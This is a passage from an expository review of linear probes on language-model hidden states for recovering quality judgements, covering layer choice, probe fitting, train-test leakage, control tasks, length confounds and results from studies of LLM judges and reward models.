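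The normalised hidden state just before the feed-forward part, about 60% of the way through the model, was a good choice. For Llama 3 8B, it raised average accuracy from 59.9% to 62.3%, while the ordinary hidden state at the same depth gave 61.3%. The best combination of layer and place within the layer gave 62.8%, but Odonnat and colleagues selected it using test results, so they present that figure as an upper bound. Across all nine models, the fixed choice raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points on average. Normalisation may help because it stops tokens with very large hidden states from dominating the average across tokens.

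These were ordinary language models, and the tasks didn't measure quality. In the reward models that Huo and colleagues probed, the top layer was best. Reward training may explain the difference, since it shapes the last hidden state to predict preferences. Odonnat and colleagues saw a similar change when they fine-tuned a vision model on a particular task. Before fine-tuning, the middle layers were best for data unlike the model's earlier training data. Afterwards, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layer.

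The best layer therefore has to be found from data, which should be separate from the test set. A model with 32 layers and eight places to read in each offers 256 possible probes. With 1,000 test examples, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 1.6 percentage points, so the best of 256 useless probes would probably look better than chance. *LUMOS* (2026) fits a probe for every layer, picks the layer with the highest AUC on a development set, and applies that probe to separate test questions.

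The choice of token matters too. *LUMOS* probes whether an answer is correct using the hidden state at the last token, which can contain information from the whole answer. Averaging over tokens keeps information that didn't reach the last token, but a single bad line in a long poem has little effect on the average.

Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give another reason to choose carefully which token a probe reads. They had a model work out nested true-or-false expressions step by step and measured how few dimensions were enough to separate "true" from "false" for a given step. The two were easiest to separate just before the model wrote that step's result, then became harder to separate until a later step needed the result. A linear probe's accuracy, however, stayed high long after the step was finished, so accuracy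 can hide large changes from one token to the next in how strongly a model represents something.

### Fitting the weights

For numerical labels, such as ratings from 1 to 5, the usual method is ridge regression, which chooses w and b to minimise

sum over examples of (w·h + b − rating)² + λ × (sum of squared weights)

Researchers use logistic regression for labels with two classes, such as "good" and "bad". It turns the probe's score for a single text into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, using that score in place of the difference between two texts' scores. Fitting minimises the same loss, usually with the penalty on the weights added.

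The penalty λ matters because hidden states have many dimensions. With 4,096 weights and a constant, a probe can almost always fit any labels perfectly on up to 4,097 examples, even random labels. A larger λ shrinks the weights, which usually improves predictions for new texts. Since the penalty applies equally to all weights, a feature that varies over a wide range can have a large effect on the prediction while adding little to the penalty. *LUMOS* avoids this by standardising the features first, so that each has the same spread.

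Chun and colleagues warn that probe results also depend on the optimiser, when training stops, how the researcher handles unequal classes, and how the data are split. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) gives a small example. A reviewer of a draft noticed that three of the four probe fits had stopped at an iteration limit, so the results depended on the number of processor threads. The dependence disappeared when Kirin fitted the probes until they converged.

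### Single answers or pairs

Kirin also studied whether to fit a probe to single replies or to pairs. The study used Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a language model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token, and Anthropic's hh-rlhf data, in which people chose between two replies that end the same conversation. Nobody had trained the model as a reward model on these choices. Kirin averaged the hidden states over the last 384 tokens of the conversation for each reply, then fitted two logistic probes.

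The single-answer probe labels each reply as chosen or rejected. The pairwise probe gets the difference between the hidden states of the two replies and predicts which one the person chose. Its score is

w·(h_A − h_B) = w·h_A − w·h_B

so it also gives each reply a score of its own and then subtracts. The two probes can represent exactly the same rankings and differ only in how the researcher finds w.

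On 8,000 unseen pairs, the pairwise probe picked the preferred reply 61.5% of the time and the single-answer probe 60.8%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 1.7 percentage points, so the two may be equally good. When the single-answer probe labelled replies one at a time, it was right only 54.9% of the time. A conversation that raises the scores of both its replies can push both above the threshold for "chosen", even though one was rejected. Taking the difference between the two replies mostly removes this shared part, just as it removes c(x) from a reward model's scores. Pairwise fitting is the more natural method for choosing between two answers to the same prompt, but Kirin's results suggest that it improves accuracy only slightly, if at all.

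An earlier version of the paper concluded that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies, because the pairwise probe did far better. The equation shows that both linear probes give each reply a separate score, so they can't settle this. Kirin therefore trained two small nonlinear networks as well, one that scores each reply separately and one that reads both together. They reached 64.9% and 65.6%, respectively. The interval for the difference runs from 0.0 to 1.4 points, which counts as unresolved under a rule Kirin fixed beforehand.

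### Held-out data

The earlier version also reported much higher accuracies of 84.5% for the pairwise probe and 95.2% for a larger, nonlinear evaluator. Kirin traced these figures to mistakes that are easy to repeat.

The 84.5% came from a leak between training and test data. For each pair, the dataset contained both the difference h_A − h_B and its negative, with opposite labels, and Kirin had split these rows at random. Many test rows were therefore negatives of training rows, and a pairwise probe that gets a row right always gets its negative right. The same kind of split lowered the single-answer probe's score. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply from the same pair was in the training data with the opposite label. The probe tended to match the reply to its conversation and repeat that label, so it scored 21.75%, far below chance. Keeping everything from one pair on the same side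 of the split solves both problems.

The evaluator takes two replies in a given order, and Kirin had always tested it with the preferred reply first. When Kirin repeated the test, the evaluator was right in 94.9% of pairs with this order, but in only 19.2% with the replies swapped. In most pairs it chose whichever reply came first. Averaging over both orders gives 64.7%. A linear probe on differences with no constant term can't have this bias, because swapping the replies only changes the sign of its score.

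A third mistake made the results look worse than they were. In the second version of the paper, the software cut off the end of long conversations, the only part where the two replies differ. This made the inputs identical for 615 of the 8,000 test pairs, and another 34 pairs had identical texts to begin with. The probe gave all 649 pairs a score of exactly zero, and each counted as an error. Counting these ties as half right raised the accuracy on that version's features from 56.5% to 60.6%.

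### Shuffled labels

Another test for such mistakes is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. The shuffled labels contain no information, so accuracy on the test set should be close to 50%. If it is clearly higher or lower, information has leaked.

Whether shuffling the labels exposes the leak depends on how the researcher shuffles them. Suppose the mirrored rows are still split at random, and the researcher flips a coin to decide which reply in each pair counts as preferred. A row and its mirror image still have opposite labels, so the probe would score well above 50% on meaningless labels and expose the leak. If the researcher instead shuffles the labels of individual rows, the labels of a row and its mirror image are no longer linked, so accuracy falls to about 50% and the leak goes unnoticed.

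### Control tasks and description length

Shuffled labels don't reveal how much a probe could learn by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. In a task such as labelling words as nouns or verbs, the control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. The representation can't contain these labels, because the researcher has just made them up. A probe can only do well by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define

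selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with 90% accuracy on the real task and 85% on the control task has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about what the model represents. "Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" found that linear probes were often more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy on the real task.

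In a control task for judgements of whole texts, the random labels should be attached to a feature that several texts share, such as topic, because a random label given to one poem can't be predicted for another. For example, a researcher could randomly choose to label poems about winter good and poems about the sea bad. A probe that learns this rule easily could also learn an accidental link between topic and preference in the real data.

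A more powerful probe is more likely to have this problem, and it may learn the real task by itself. In the earlier example, a hidden state represented separately whether a poem rhymes and whether it is funny, and a later layer gave extra credit for both together. A neural network probe that reads the earlier state can learn from the labels to combine the two properties, although the model hasn't combined them yet. In the extreme case, a probe as large as a language model reads the first vectors of all tokens, which amount to the text itself. With enough labels, it could learn to judge poems from scratch, and its accuracy would then reflect its own training rather than anything the model had computed. A linear probe can learn much less on its own, so its success is better evidence about the hidden state.

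Linear probes aren't entirely safe from this either. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed nonlinear functions of two variables into an untrained network with random weights. Once the network's output had about 100 numbers, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly. But when they predicted the output from the two variables, they could explain only about 20% of its variation in a wide random network, compared with over 99% in a network trained, with a penalty on its weights, to recover the variables. So a property can be easy to decode even if it makes up only a small part of the representation. The simulation is much simpler than a language model judging a poem, but it supports fitting the same probe to an untrained copy of the model as a simple check. For a reward model, another useful comparison is the language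 model it was built from.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both a probe's final performance and how easily it learns the labels. One version of their method goes through the data in blocks, training the probe on the blocks so far and using it to predict the labels of the next block. It then adds up −log₂ of the probability the probe gave to each correct label. The total is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the representations, and a lower total means the labels are easier to extract.

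Suppose there are 8,000 pairs and two probes that both end at 75% accuracy. Guessing takes one bit per pair, or 8,000 bits in total. A probe that is right 75% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 0.75 needs about 0.81 bits per pair. If one probe reaches this level almost immediately, its total is about 6,490 bits. If the other stays at chance for the first 4,000 pairs and then reaches it, its total is about 7,245 bits. The second probe needed many more labels to reach the same accuracy, which suggests that the property is less accessible in the representation it reads.

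### Taking out length and other surface features

A probe can pass all of these tests and still measure something simple, such as length, because length predicts the labels in many datasets. The easiest check is to test how well length alone predicts them. In Kirin's data, always choosing the longer reply was right in 51.8% of pairs. A logistic regression on the differences in length and in the size of the hidden states reached 52.9%, 8.6 points below the pairwise probe. As Kirin points out, this shows that the probe does better than these simple rules, but not how much it relies on length in other ways.

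A stricter method is residualisation, which removes the part of the probe's score that surface features predict. Suppose the second winter poem is 80 words longer than the first, and each additional word is associated with a 0.02 higher score in the training data. Length then accounts for 80 × 0.02 = 1.6 of the 2.0-point gap between the poems' probe scores, leaving 0.4. ArmoRM corrects for verbosity in much the same way. A researcher can also remove length from the hidden states before fitting the probe, by predicting each number in them from length and subtracting the prediction.

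Ordinary regression removes only linear effects. If raters like medium-length poems and dislike very short and very long ones, length can be uncorrelated with the score and still determine much of it. Adding the square of the length to the regression, or comparing only poems of similar length, handles this case. Residualisation can also remove too much. If a longer answer is better because it covers a case that the shorter one leaves out, subtracting the effect of length also removes some of the quality the probe was meant to measure.

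## How well linear probes recover judgements of quality

Much of the best evidence for probes comes from LLM judges rather than reward models. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared the verdicts of 50 open-model judges with the predictions of probes fitted to the same judges' hidden states.

### Judges on misleading pairs

The main test used the adversarial part of LLMBar, a set of answer pairs for checking whether a judge can tell which answer follows the instructions. In the adversarial pairs, the answer that doesn't follow the instructions looks better on the surface. For example, if the instructions were to write a haiku about winter, the pair might be a plain haiku and a polished sonnet.

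Each judge read the prompt with both answers and chose one. On average, the judges agreed with the human label on 48.3% of pairs. When Mukherjee and Sitaram ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results, agreement fell to 45.6%. It fell because a judge that always picks the first answer is right half the time, which hides how often it would otherwise pick the worse answer because it is longer. Overall, 72% of the judges scored below 50%, although the median judge scored 89% on LLMBar's easy pairs.

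The two probes read the hidden states at the position where the judge gives its verdict. The smaller one, the lens probe, uses the logit lens to measure how strongly the model favours answer A after each layer. For a model with 40 layers this gives 40 numbers, and the probe is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. The larger probe compresses the hidden states to 48 numbers, keeping the directions in which they vary most, and fits its weights to those. On held-out pairs, the lens probe was right 75.8% of the time and the larger probe 84.6%.

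However, the shorter answer is the right choice in 79.9% of these pairs, so the probes could have learned little more than length. To test this, Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the effects of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, and refitted the probes. The lens probe's accuracy fell to 61.0% and the larger probe's to 68.6%, compared with 50.0% and 50.7% for shuffled labels. On a subset of pairs with balanced lengths, a probe was right 68.4% of the time, while the judges' averaged verdicts were right 48.2% of the time.

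About half of the larger probe's lead over chance therefore came from surface features, or from real qualities that go along with them. The other half is good evidence that the hidden states contain information, not reflected in the verdict, about which answer is better. Editing the hidden states in the middle layers could also change a verdict, but Mukherjee and Sitaram don't claim that the judges used the information the probes found.

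### Eight benchmarks and the role of length

They made the same comparison on seven more benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy of the 50 judges, in percent. "Length only" is a classifier that uses only the lengths of the two answers and learns from each benchmark's labels whether longer or shorter answers tend to win.

| Benchmark | Length only | Verdict | Verdict, both orders | Lens probe | Larger probe |
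|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 62.0 | 68.4 | 84.0 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar (adversarial) | 80 | 48.3 | 45.6 | 75.8 | 84.6 |
| RewardBench (easy) | 77 | 69.0 | 81.5 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 62.6 | 69.7 | 73.9 | 75.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 56.6 | 61.6 | 62.3 | 63.1 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 51.6 | 54.5 | 54.0 | 54.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51 | 56.4 | 60.8 | 62.2 | 64.7 |
| hh-rlhf | 49 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 56.3 | 55.5 |

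Both probes beat the single verdict on every benchmark. Running the judge in both orders is a fairer baseline, because it needs no labels and the probes also read both orders. The larger probe beats that baseline by 39 points on LLMBar and 22 on RewardBench 2, but by less than 3 points on average across the other six benchmarks, and it does worse on hh-rlhf.

The length-only classifier beats the lens probe on LLMBar and both probes on RewardBench 2. It would be a poor general judge, since its accuracy is close to chance on the last three benchmarks in the table. Mukherjee and Sitaram use its accuracy, which they call the surface-confound score, to predict whether a probe is worth fitting. Across the eight benchmarks, the score has a rank correlation of 0.90 with the lens probe's gain over the single verdict. The correlation stays between 0.86 and 0.96 if any one benchmark is left out. Scores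 from one run also predicted the gains in a second run, with a correlation of 0.95. Because both runs used the same eight benchmarks, this result shows that the measurements are repeatable but is little evidence that a ninth benchmark would fit the pattern. As a rule of thumb, they suggest reading the hidden states when length alone predicts at least 75% of the labels.

Mukherjee and Sitaram's explanation for the correlation is that judges go wrong where length is misleading, and a probe can recover the better judgement from the hidden states. Another possible explanation is that a probe can also use length, so it does better wherever length predicts the labels. Both probably contribute, to degrees that vary by benchmark. On RewardBench 2, the nine surface features alone predict 98% of the labels, and once their effects are removed, the probe is only 8.6 points better than with shuffled labels.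 On LLMBar, the larger probe keeps a lead of 18 points.

A probe that relies on one benchmark's regularities should do badly on another, and a probe fitted on LLMBar did lose 29 points on RewardBench 2, apparently relative to the judges' own verdicts. When Mukherjee and Sitaram left each of the eight benchmarks out of the fitting in turn, the probe beat the verdict on only one. A version fitted to several pooled datasets did transfer to new ones, gaining 3 points.

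Probes transferred somewhat better from one judge to another. A probe fitted to 49 judges and applied to the 50th, without using any of that judge's labels, improved on the judge's own verdicts by 7.7 points on LLMBar but did slightly worse than them on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also used the probes to label training data. They trained a small language model on LLMBar pairs labelled by a judge, a probe or people, then measured how often its rankings of new pairs matched people's. Its accuracy was 46.3% with the judge's verdicts, 78.7% with the probe's labels and 82.5% with the human labels. The test had only 80 pairs, and the model could have scored well by learning to prefer short answers. On RewardBench 2, the probe's labels improved accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

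### Reward models

There is less evidence about reward models. Mukherjee and Sitaram report that the score at the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.055 with human labels, compared with 0.355 for a reading from the best middle layer. This would mean that a reward model can lose a lot of information about people's preferences in its last few layers, even though those layers were trained to predict preferences.

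The result needs some caution because the paper doesn't name its dataset. A correlation of 0.055 is very low for models meant to predict human choices, so the data may be unusual. If the paper compared scores across different prompts, the arbitrary offset each prompt can have would also lower the correlation. Picking the best of several dozen layers may also have inflated the higher figure. ArmoRM's improvement over its original head is firmer evidence for the general point.

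### Grading one answer at a time

Judges often grade a single answer instead of comparing two. Mukherjee and Sitaram expected probes to have no advantage here, because no second answer can win by being longer or coming first. They tested this on two sets of answers in Indian languages, each with 80 human grades. On the first set, the rank correlation with the human grades was −0.006 for the judges' own grades and 0.017 for the probe. On the second, it was 0.013 for the judges' own grades and −0.053 for the probe.

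The probes did no better than the judges' own grades, but those grades were also unrelated to the human ones. With 80 texts, even a useless grader will often get a correlation of 0.1 in either direction. The experiment therefore can't show that a judge's grade preserves the information in its hidden states, since it detected none in either. The models may have understood these texts poorly, or 80 labels may have been too few to fit a probe. Grading one answer at a time also doesn't rule out a length bias, since a judge may give longer answers higher grades.

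Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, found clear gains from looking inside a judge that grades single answers. They first measured how crude the printed grades are. When 12 judges graded each answer ten times with random sampling, even the most consistent judges gave their most frequent grade only 70 to 80% of the time. Ties were also common. On a scale from 1 to 5, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave the better answer (according to GPT-4) a higher grade in 50.1% of pairs and gave both answers the same grade in 42.5%.

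A simple remedy is to use the probabilities that the model assigns to all possible grades:

expected grade = sum over grades n of n × P(n)

Suppose a judge gives one winter poem a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives another a 90% chance of a 7 and a 10% chance of an 8. The most likely grade is 7 for both, but the expected grades are 7.4 and 7.1. Using the expected grade therefore breaks the tie without a probe or labels.

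Girrbach and colleagues compared expected grades with the probability that the judge outputs "yes" when asked whether an answer is good, and with a probe on the judge's hidden state. The methods based on probabilities improved average accuracy on pairs by up to 5 points over printed grades on a scale from 1 to 10. Expected grades also had the strongest correlations with ratings of single answers, averaging nearly 0.6 for the best models. The probes were most useful for models whose output probabilities predicted quality poorly, such as Prometheus, which was trained as a judge and didn't follow the new prompts. So some of the information that a printed grade leaves out can be recovered from the output probabilities without a probe.

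*Beyond the Surface* (Lai, Zheng and colleagues) extends this idea to the earlier layers with a method called LAGER. LAGER applies the logit lens at every layer and keeps only the logits for the possible grades. It takes a weighted sum of each grade's logits across the layers, turns the sums into probabilities and computes the expected grade. The layer weights can be equal or fitted to labels.

On three sets of graded answers, LAGER improved agreement with human grades by up to 7.5% over the best alternative, and its highest rank correlation was 0.545. Grades from the middle-to-upper layers often matched human grades better than those from the last layer. Using expected grades instead of the most likely ones raised the correlation by up to 0.17, and fitting the layer weights raised it by up to 0.10. For one model, InternLM, the last layer alone was sometimes better than a combination of layers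 with unfitted weights.

Mukherjee and Sitaram argue that LAGER's gain doesn't contradict their null result, because reading a judge's internal states should help only where the output step introduces errors, such as badly calibrated grades. This is plausible and fits the results of Girrbach and colleagues. Another, simpler reason is that LAGER makes a judge's grades more precise, which can help only if those grades already correlate with human grades. They did on the datasets that Lai and colleagues used, but in the null result the correlation was about zero both at the output and at the best layer.

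### Creative writing

LLMBar tests whether an answer follows instructions, which people can agree on fairly easily. For judgements closer to taste, the most relevant study is *JudgeBreak*, a paper listed on the website of the machine learning conference ICML. It covers 95 evaluation settings, including creative writing, summaries, safety, 10 languages and 33 genres. Linear probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-32B averaged 78.1% accuracy on pairs, compared with 70.1% for the best external evaluator. The external evaluators included reward models and a GPT-5.4 judge working from a prompt alone. The probes came first in 43 of the 95 settings, fewer than half, and their largest gains were in the settings where the other methods did worst. On specialised texts such as academic reviews and advertising copy, for example, they were right 85% of the time, compared with 57%.

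Choosing the layer by cross-validation improved the probes' accuracy by 8 points on average, which is as large as their lead over the best external evaluator. A probe at a poorly chosen layer might therefore have had no lead. The best layer also differed between model architectures.

Experts judged creative writing on 14 dimensions of quality, and the probes predicted their judgements with 96% accuracy per dimension. Reward models were right only 11 to 15% of the time and usually scored the worse text higher on every dimension. *JudgeBreak* reports this as a gap of 80 points and suggests that training on ordinary preference data can produce scores that contradict expert taste.

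This is a serious problem for anyone who uses those reward models to choose between stories. But the 80-point gap overstates the difference in how much information the two methods have. Reversing every choice of a reward model with 11 to 15% accuracy would give 85 to 89% accuracy. A handful of expert labels would show that the scores need reversing, and the probe would then lead by 7 to 11 points. The reward models evidently respond strongly to something that matters to the experts, but in the wrong direction.

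The same reversal on all 14 dimensions also suggests that their rankings largely overlap. If the experts disliked a certain polished style and marked it down on every dimension, a probe that detected this style could score well on all of them without distinguishing, say, originality from pacing. A researcher could test for this with pairs in which one text is better on one dimension and worse on another.

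### When annotators disagree

In *JudgeBreak*, every method levelled off near chance where annotators disagreed about quality. The best accuracy was 57% on both PRISM, a cross-cultural preference dataset, and creativity judgements from Chatbot Arena. No probe can predict an effectively random choice better than chance, but the exact limit on accuracy depends on how the labels were made.

Suppose that for a given pair, a share q of raters prefers A. Two randomly chosen raters agree with probability

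q² + (1 − q)²

If a fraction q of raters prefer one answer in a pair, the best possible predictor picks the majority's choice and matches a single rater with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is larger. If raters split 77% to 23% on every pair, two raters agree 0.77² + 0.23² = 64.6% of the time, while the best predictor matches a rater 77% of the time. So a predictor can match a rater more often than another rater does, because it can follow the majority on every pair and individual raters sometimes don't.

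This explains how Mukherjee and Sitaram's larger probe could reach 75.6% on MT-Bench, although they put the agreement between two people at 64.6%. At that level of agreement, accuracy against one person's labels can be at most 77%, or less if some pairs divide the raters more than others. The probe would then predict the majority's choice almost perfectly. But other researchers report 80% agreement for the same benchmark, which would raise the limit to as much as 89%. Such figures depend on details such as how researchers count ties, so a comparison with "human agreement" means little without those details. The limit is also higher if the label is a majority vote, because voting averages out some of the raters' quirks.

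By the same formula, if disagreement among raters alone limits accuracy to 57%, two raters should agree on 51 to 57% of pairs. Anyone with several ratings per pair can check this. If raters agree much more often, the methods are failing to capture something the raters' judgements have in common.

The limit also applies only to predictors that use the texts alone. If half the readers always preferred rhyming poems and the other half always preferred free verse, each reader would be consistent, but no probe using only the poems could do better than chance. A probe that was also given the reader's identity could be right every time. PRISM's participants may differ in this way, so an accuracy of 57% doesn't necessarily mean they lacked clear preferences.

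A probe's low accuracy may reflect a weak method rather than noisy labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes were right on only about 56% of hh-rlhf pairs, while Kirin's linear probe reached 61.5% on the same dataset, though with a different model and a different sample of pairs.

### Labels from the test data

Most of these comparisons give the probe an advantage because researchers fit it to labels from the same source as the test data. The judge gets only a prompt, and the reward model was usually trained on other people's choices. Some of the probe's lead may therefore come from fitting these particular raters' preferences, which any method could learn from the same labels.

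*LitBench* (2026), a creative writing benchmark, contains 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories for training and 2,480 for testing. The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with people's preferences on 73% of the test pairs, while reward models trained on the *LitBench* pairs reached 78%. Training on labels from the same source as the test pairs thus raised agreement by 5 percentage points without any probe. In *JudgeBreak*, automatically optimising the GPT-5.4 judge's prompt narrowed the probes' lead on some tasks, but not on the hardest creative and specialised ones.

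Mukherjee and Sitaram compared the lens probe with LoRA fine-tuning more directly, giving both the same 256 human labels. Averaged over four judges and three benchmarks, accuracy was 55.0% for the judge's own verdict, 63.4% for the probe and 72.4% for LoRA. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the probe reached 59.2%, below the verdict's 66.7%, and LoRA reached 75.3%. In another experiment with 3,349 labels, the probe reached 75.3%, while retraining all the weights of a 24-billion-parameter judge reached 65.9%. They retrained with standard settings and warn that better ones might change the result.

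By contrast, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, found that probes beat both LoRA and full fine-tuning of Gemma 2 models at every size they tested, given the same number of labels. Together, these results don't settle whether probes make better use of labels than fine-tuning does. Probes clearly take little compute, though. The lens probe in the experiment with 3,349 labels has 41 parameters, while the retrained judge has 23.6 billion.

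Labels can also come from a stronger model, as in INSPECTOR, a method that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, grade solutions to maths and science problems from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as logic and fluency. They then fitted classifiers, some nonlinear, to the hidden states of smaller models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, often using fewer than 100 examples per grade. The classifiers predicted the grades much better than the small models did when prompted to grade the solutions themselves.

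Li and colleagues infer from this that evaluating a text takes less capacity than writing one. This may be true, but the target was DeepSeek's grade, so a classifier that copied DeepSeek's mistakes would count as accurate. The result is stronger evidence that small models can imitate a large judge than that they can recognise good work.

### Probes with other labels or none

Maiya and colleagues tested how much a probe depends on labels from the test data by fitting it on other data and by fitting it without labels. They showed a model two texts and asked which was better in some respect, such as coherence, then added a sentence saying that the better one was Choice 1 or Choice 2. They recorded the hidden state at the final "1" or "2" in both versions and subtracted one from the other, which cancels most of what the two states have in common, such as the topic of the texts. They also subtracted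 the average hidden state of each version to remove the general difference between the tokens "1" and "2".

A supervised probe fits weights to these differences using human labels. An unsupervised probe uses no labels and takes the direction in which the differences vary most, assuming that this variation reflects whether the added sentence fits the model's own assessment. The direction's sign is arbitrary, so someone still has to decide which end means "Choice 1 is better", but this requires much less information than fitting thousands of weights.

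On MT-Bench, both kinds of probe reached an F1 score of about 0.8 against the majority vote of human raters. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, and is close to accuracy when the classes and the errors are balanced. Across six other datasets and four model families, the unsupervised probes beat prompting in every case except the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. Prompting, like the probes, used both orders of each pair. Since the unsupervised probes were trained without labels, labels from the test data can't explain the whole advantage of probes.

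The unsupervised probes also transferred well. For Llama 3.1 70B, Maiya and colleagues fitted probes on each of the six datasets and tested them on the other five. Three datasets contain human ratings of news summaries or short stories, and the other three test common sense, for example through choosing which of two endings fits a story. Supervised probes fitted to one set of quality ratings scored only 0.62 to 0.67 on the other two. Unsupervised probes scored 0.70 to 0.77 on the quality ratings, whichever dataset they were fitted to. Even a supervised probe fitted to story endings scored 0.71 to 0.78 on the quality ratings, higher than supervised probes fitted to other quality ratings. Training on quality labels seems to have made the probes rely on features specific to one dataset and its raters.

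In a similar test, Maiya and colleagues fitted probes only to LLMBar's ordinary pairs and applied them to its misleading, adversarial pairs. Accuracy fell for both the probes and prompting, but the probes lost much less on all but one of the adversarial subsets. This is stronger evidence than the 84.6% in Mukherjee and Sitaram's study that the hidden states contain a usable judgement, because these probes had no labels from the adversarial pairs and so couldn't learn from them that shorter answers tend to win.

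An unsupervised probe is fitted without any data from the raters, so it is likely to find the model's own assessment. Its agreement with people then depends on how closely the model's assessment matches theirs. For Llama 3.1 70B, the unsupervised probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on story endings, but none scored above 0.77 on the quality of summaries and stories.

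## The argument that evaluative meaning is nonlinear

In many of these experiments, linear probes predict judgements of stories and summaries only moderately well. Noisy labels explain some of this. Another possible explanation is that a weighted sum is the wrong kind of formula for quality, however many labels the researcher has. The argument goes like this:

1. Whether a property makes a text better or worse depends on the text's other properties and on the context.
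2. A linear probe gives each property a fixed weight and adds up the results.
3. Therefore, a linear probe can't measure how good a text is.

The first premise is hard to deny, since a joke can improve a wedding speech and ruin a letter of condolence. The argument goes wrong in the second premise, which sounds like the definition of a linear probe. An example with two properties shows how far that premise is true.

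### Confidence and correctness

Suppose an answer counts as good if its tone matches its accuracy, meaning it is either confident and right or hedged and wrong. Let c be 1 for a confident answer and −1 for a hedged one, and let r be 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

| Answer | c | r | c × r | Good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Hedged and right | −1 | 1 | −1 | no |
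| Confident and wrong | 1 | −1 | −1 | no |
| Hedged and wrong | −1 | −1 | 1 | yes |

A linear rule computes w₁c + w₂r + b and classifies an answer as good if the result is positive. The scores of the two good answers add up to 2b because their c and r terms cancel, and the same is true of the two bad answers. No linear rule can get all four cases right, because b would have to be both positive and negative. The rule c + r − 1 gets three right and misclassifies the answer that is hedged and wrong.

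Logistic regression does even worse. If all four cases are equally common, half of the confident answers are good and so are half of the right ones, so neither property predicts the label by itself. The loss is lowest when both weights and the constant are zero, so the fitted probe gives every answer a 50% chance of being good. If the researcher adds the product c × r as a third feature, a probe with a weight of 1 on it and 0 on everything else classifies all four cases correctly.

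The example is extreme, because most people prefer a right answer to a wrong one whatever the tone. A more realistic ranking, from best to worst, is confident and right, hedged and right, hedged and wrong, then confident and wrong. A linear rule with a large weight on correctness and a small positive weight on confidence orders five of the six pairs correctly, but it prefers the confident wrong answer to the hedged wrong one. No linear rule orders all six correctly, because confidence would need a positive weight for right answers and a negative one for wrong answers. A linear probe can therefore be quite accurate overall and still misorder every pair whose order depends on a particular combination of features.

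### Brevity and the prompt

The same problem arises between an answer and its prompt. Suppose a hidden state contains a number s for how brief the answer is and a number q that is 1 if the prompt asks for a short answer and −1 if it asks for a detailed one. A linear probe gives the answer the score w₁s + w₂q. For two answers to the same prompt, q is the same, so the difference in their scores is

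w₁(s_A − s_B)

The prompt no longer affects which answer scores higher. If w₁ is positive, the probe scores the shorter answer higher for every prompt, including one that asks for a detailed guide to replacing a boiler. If w₁ is negative, it scores the longer answer higher, even when the user asked for a single word.

Now suppose the hidden state also contains the product s × q, and the probe gives it the weight w₃. The difference gains the term

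w₃ × q × (s_A − s_B)

which changes sign with the prompt. The probe can now favour brevity when the prompt asks for it and detail when it doesn't. It is still a weighted sum, and it can do this only because the state already contains the product.

ArmoRM handles the problem outside the hidden state, with a gate that sets different weights for each prompt. An ordinary reward head has no gate, so the layers below it have to combine prompt and answer.

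### What the earlier layers can compute

They are able to do so. Two units of a feed-forward layer are enough to compute the product of c and r:

c × r = max(0, c + r) + max(0, −c − r) − 1

This gives 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 for the answer that is confident and right, and 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 for the one that is hedged and right. When the layer adds the result to the hidden state, the state gains a direction along which both good answers score 1 and both bad ones score −1. So the second premise holds for the numbers in the hidden state, which a probe can only weight and add, but not for the properties of the text, because a linear function of the hidden state can be a nonlinear function of those properties.

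*Emergent World Representations* (2022) provides a real example from Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs. It tested whether a small GPT-style model trained only on sequences of moves represented the resulting position in its hidden states. Linear probes for the contents of each square did poorly, while a small neural network did much better. On a copy of the model with random weights, the neural network did almost no better than the linear probe. The trained model therefore seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

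Nanda and colleagues (2023) later found that linear probes could tell black discs from white ones only 62 to 75% of the time, but could tell the current player's discs from the opponent's 99% of the time, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts. A disc is black if it belongs to the current player and that player is black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the current player is white. This has the same structure as confidence and correctness. The model represented whose disc it was along a direction, but the black and white labels combined that property with whose turn it was.

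A linear probe can fail because the researcher chose the wrong property to probe for. For example, a probe for whether people like short answers might do badly, while a probe for whether the length suits the request does well on the same hidden states.

Language models can also build up such combinations in text. Chun and colleagues used nested true-or-false expressions containing "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. No weighted sum of the inputs can compute it, yet "true" and "false" became easy to separate linearly just before the model wrote each result. The same happened when the model had to compare details from an applicant's description, such as age and income, with given thresholds and combine the outcomes into a decision.

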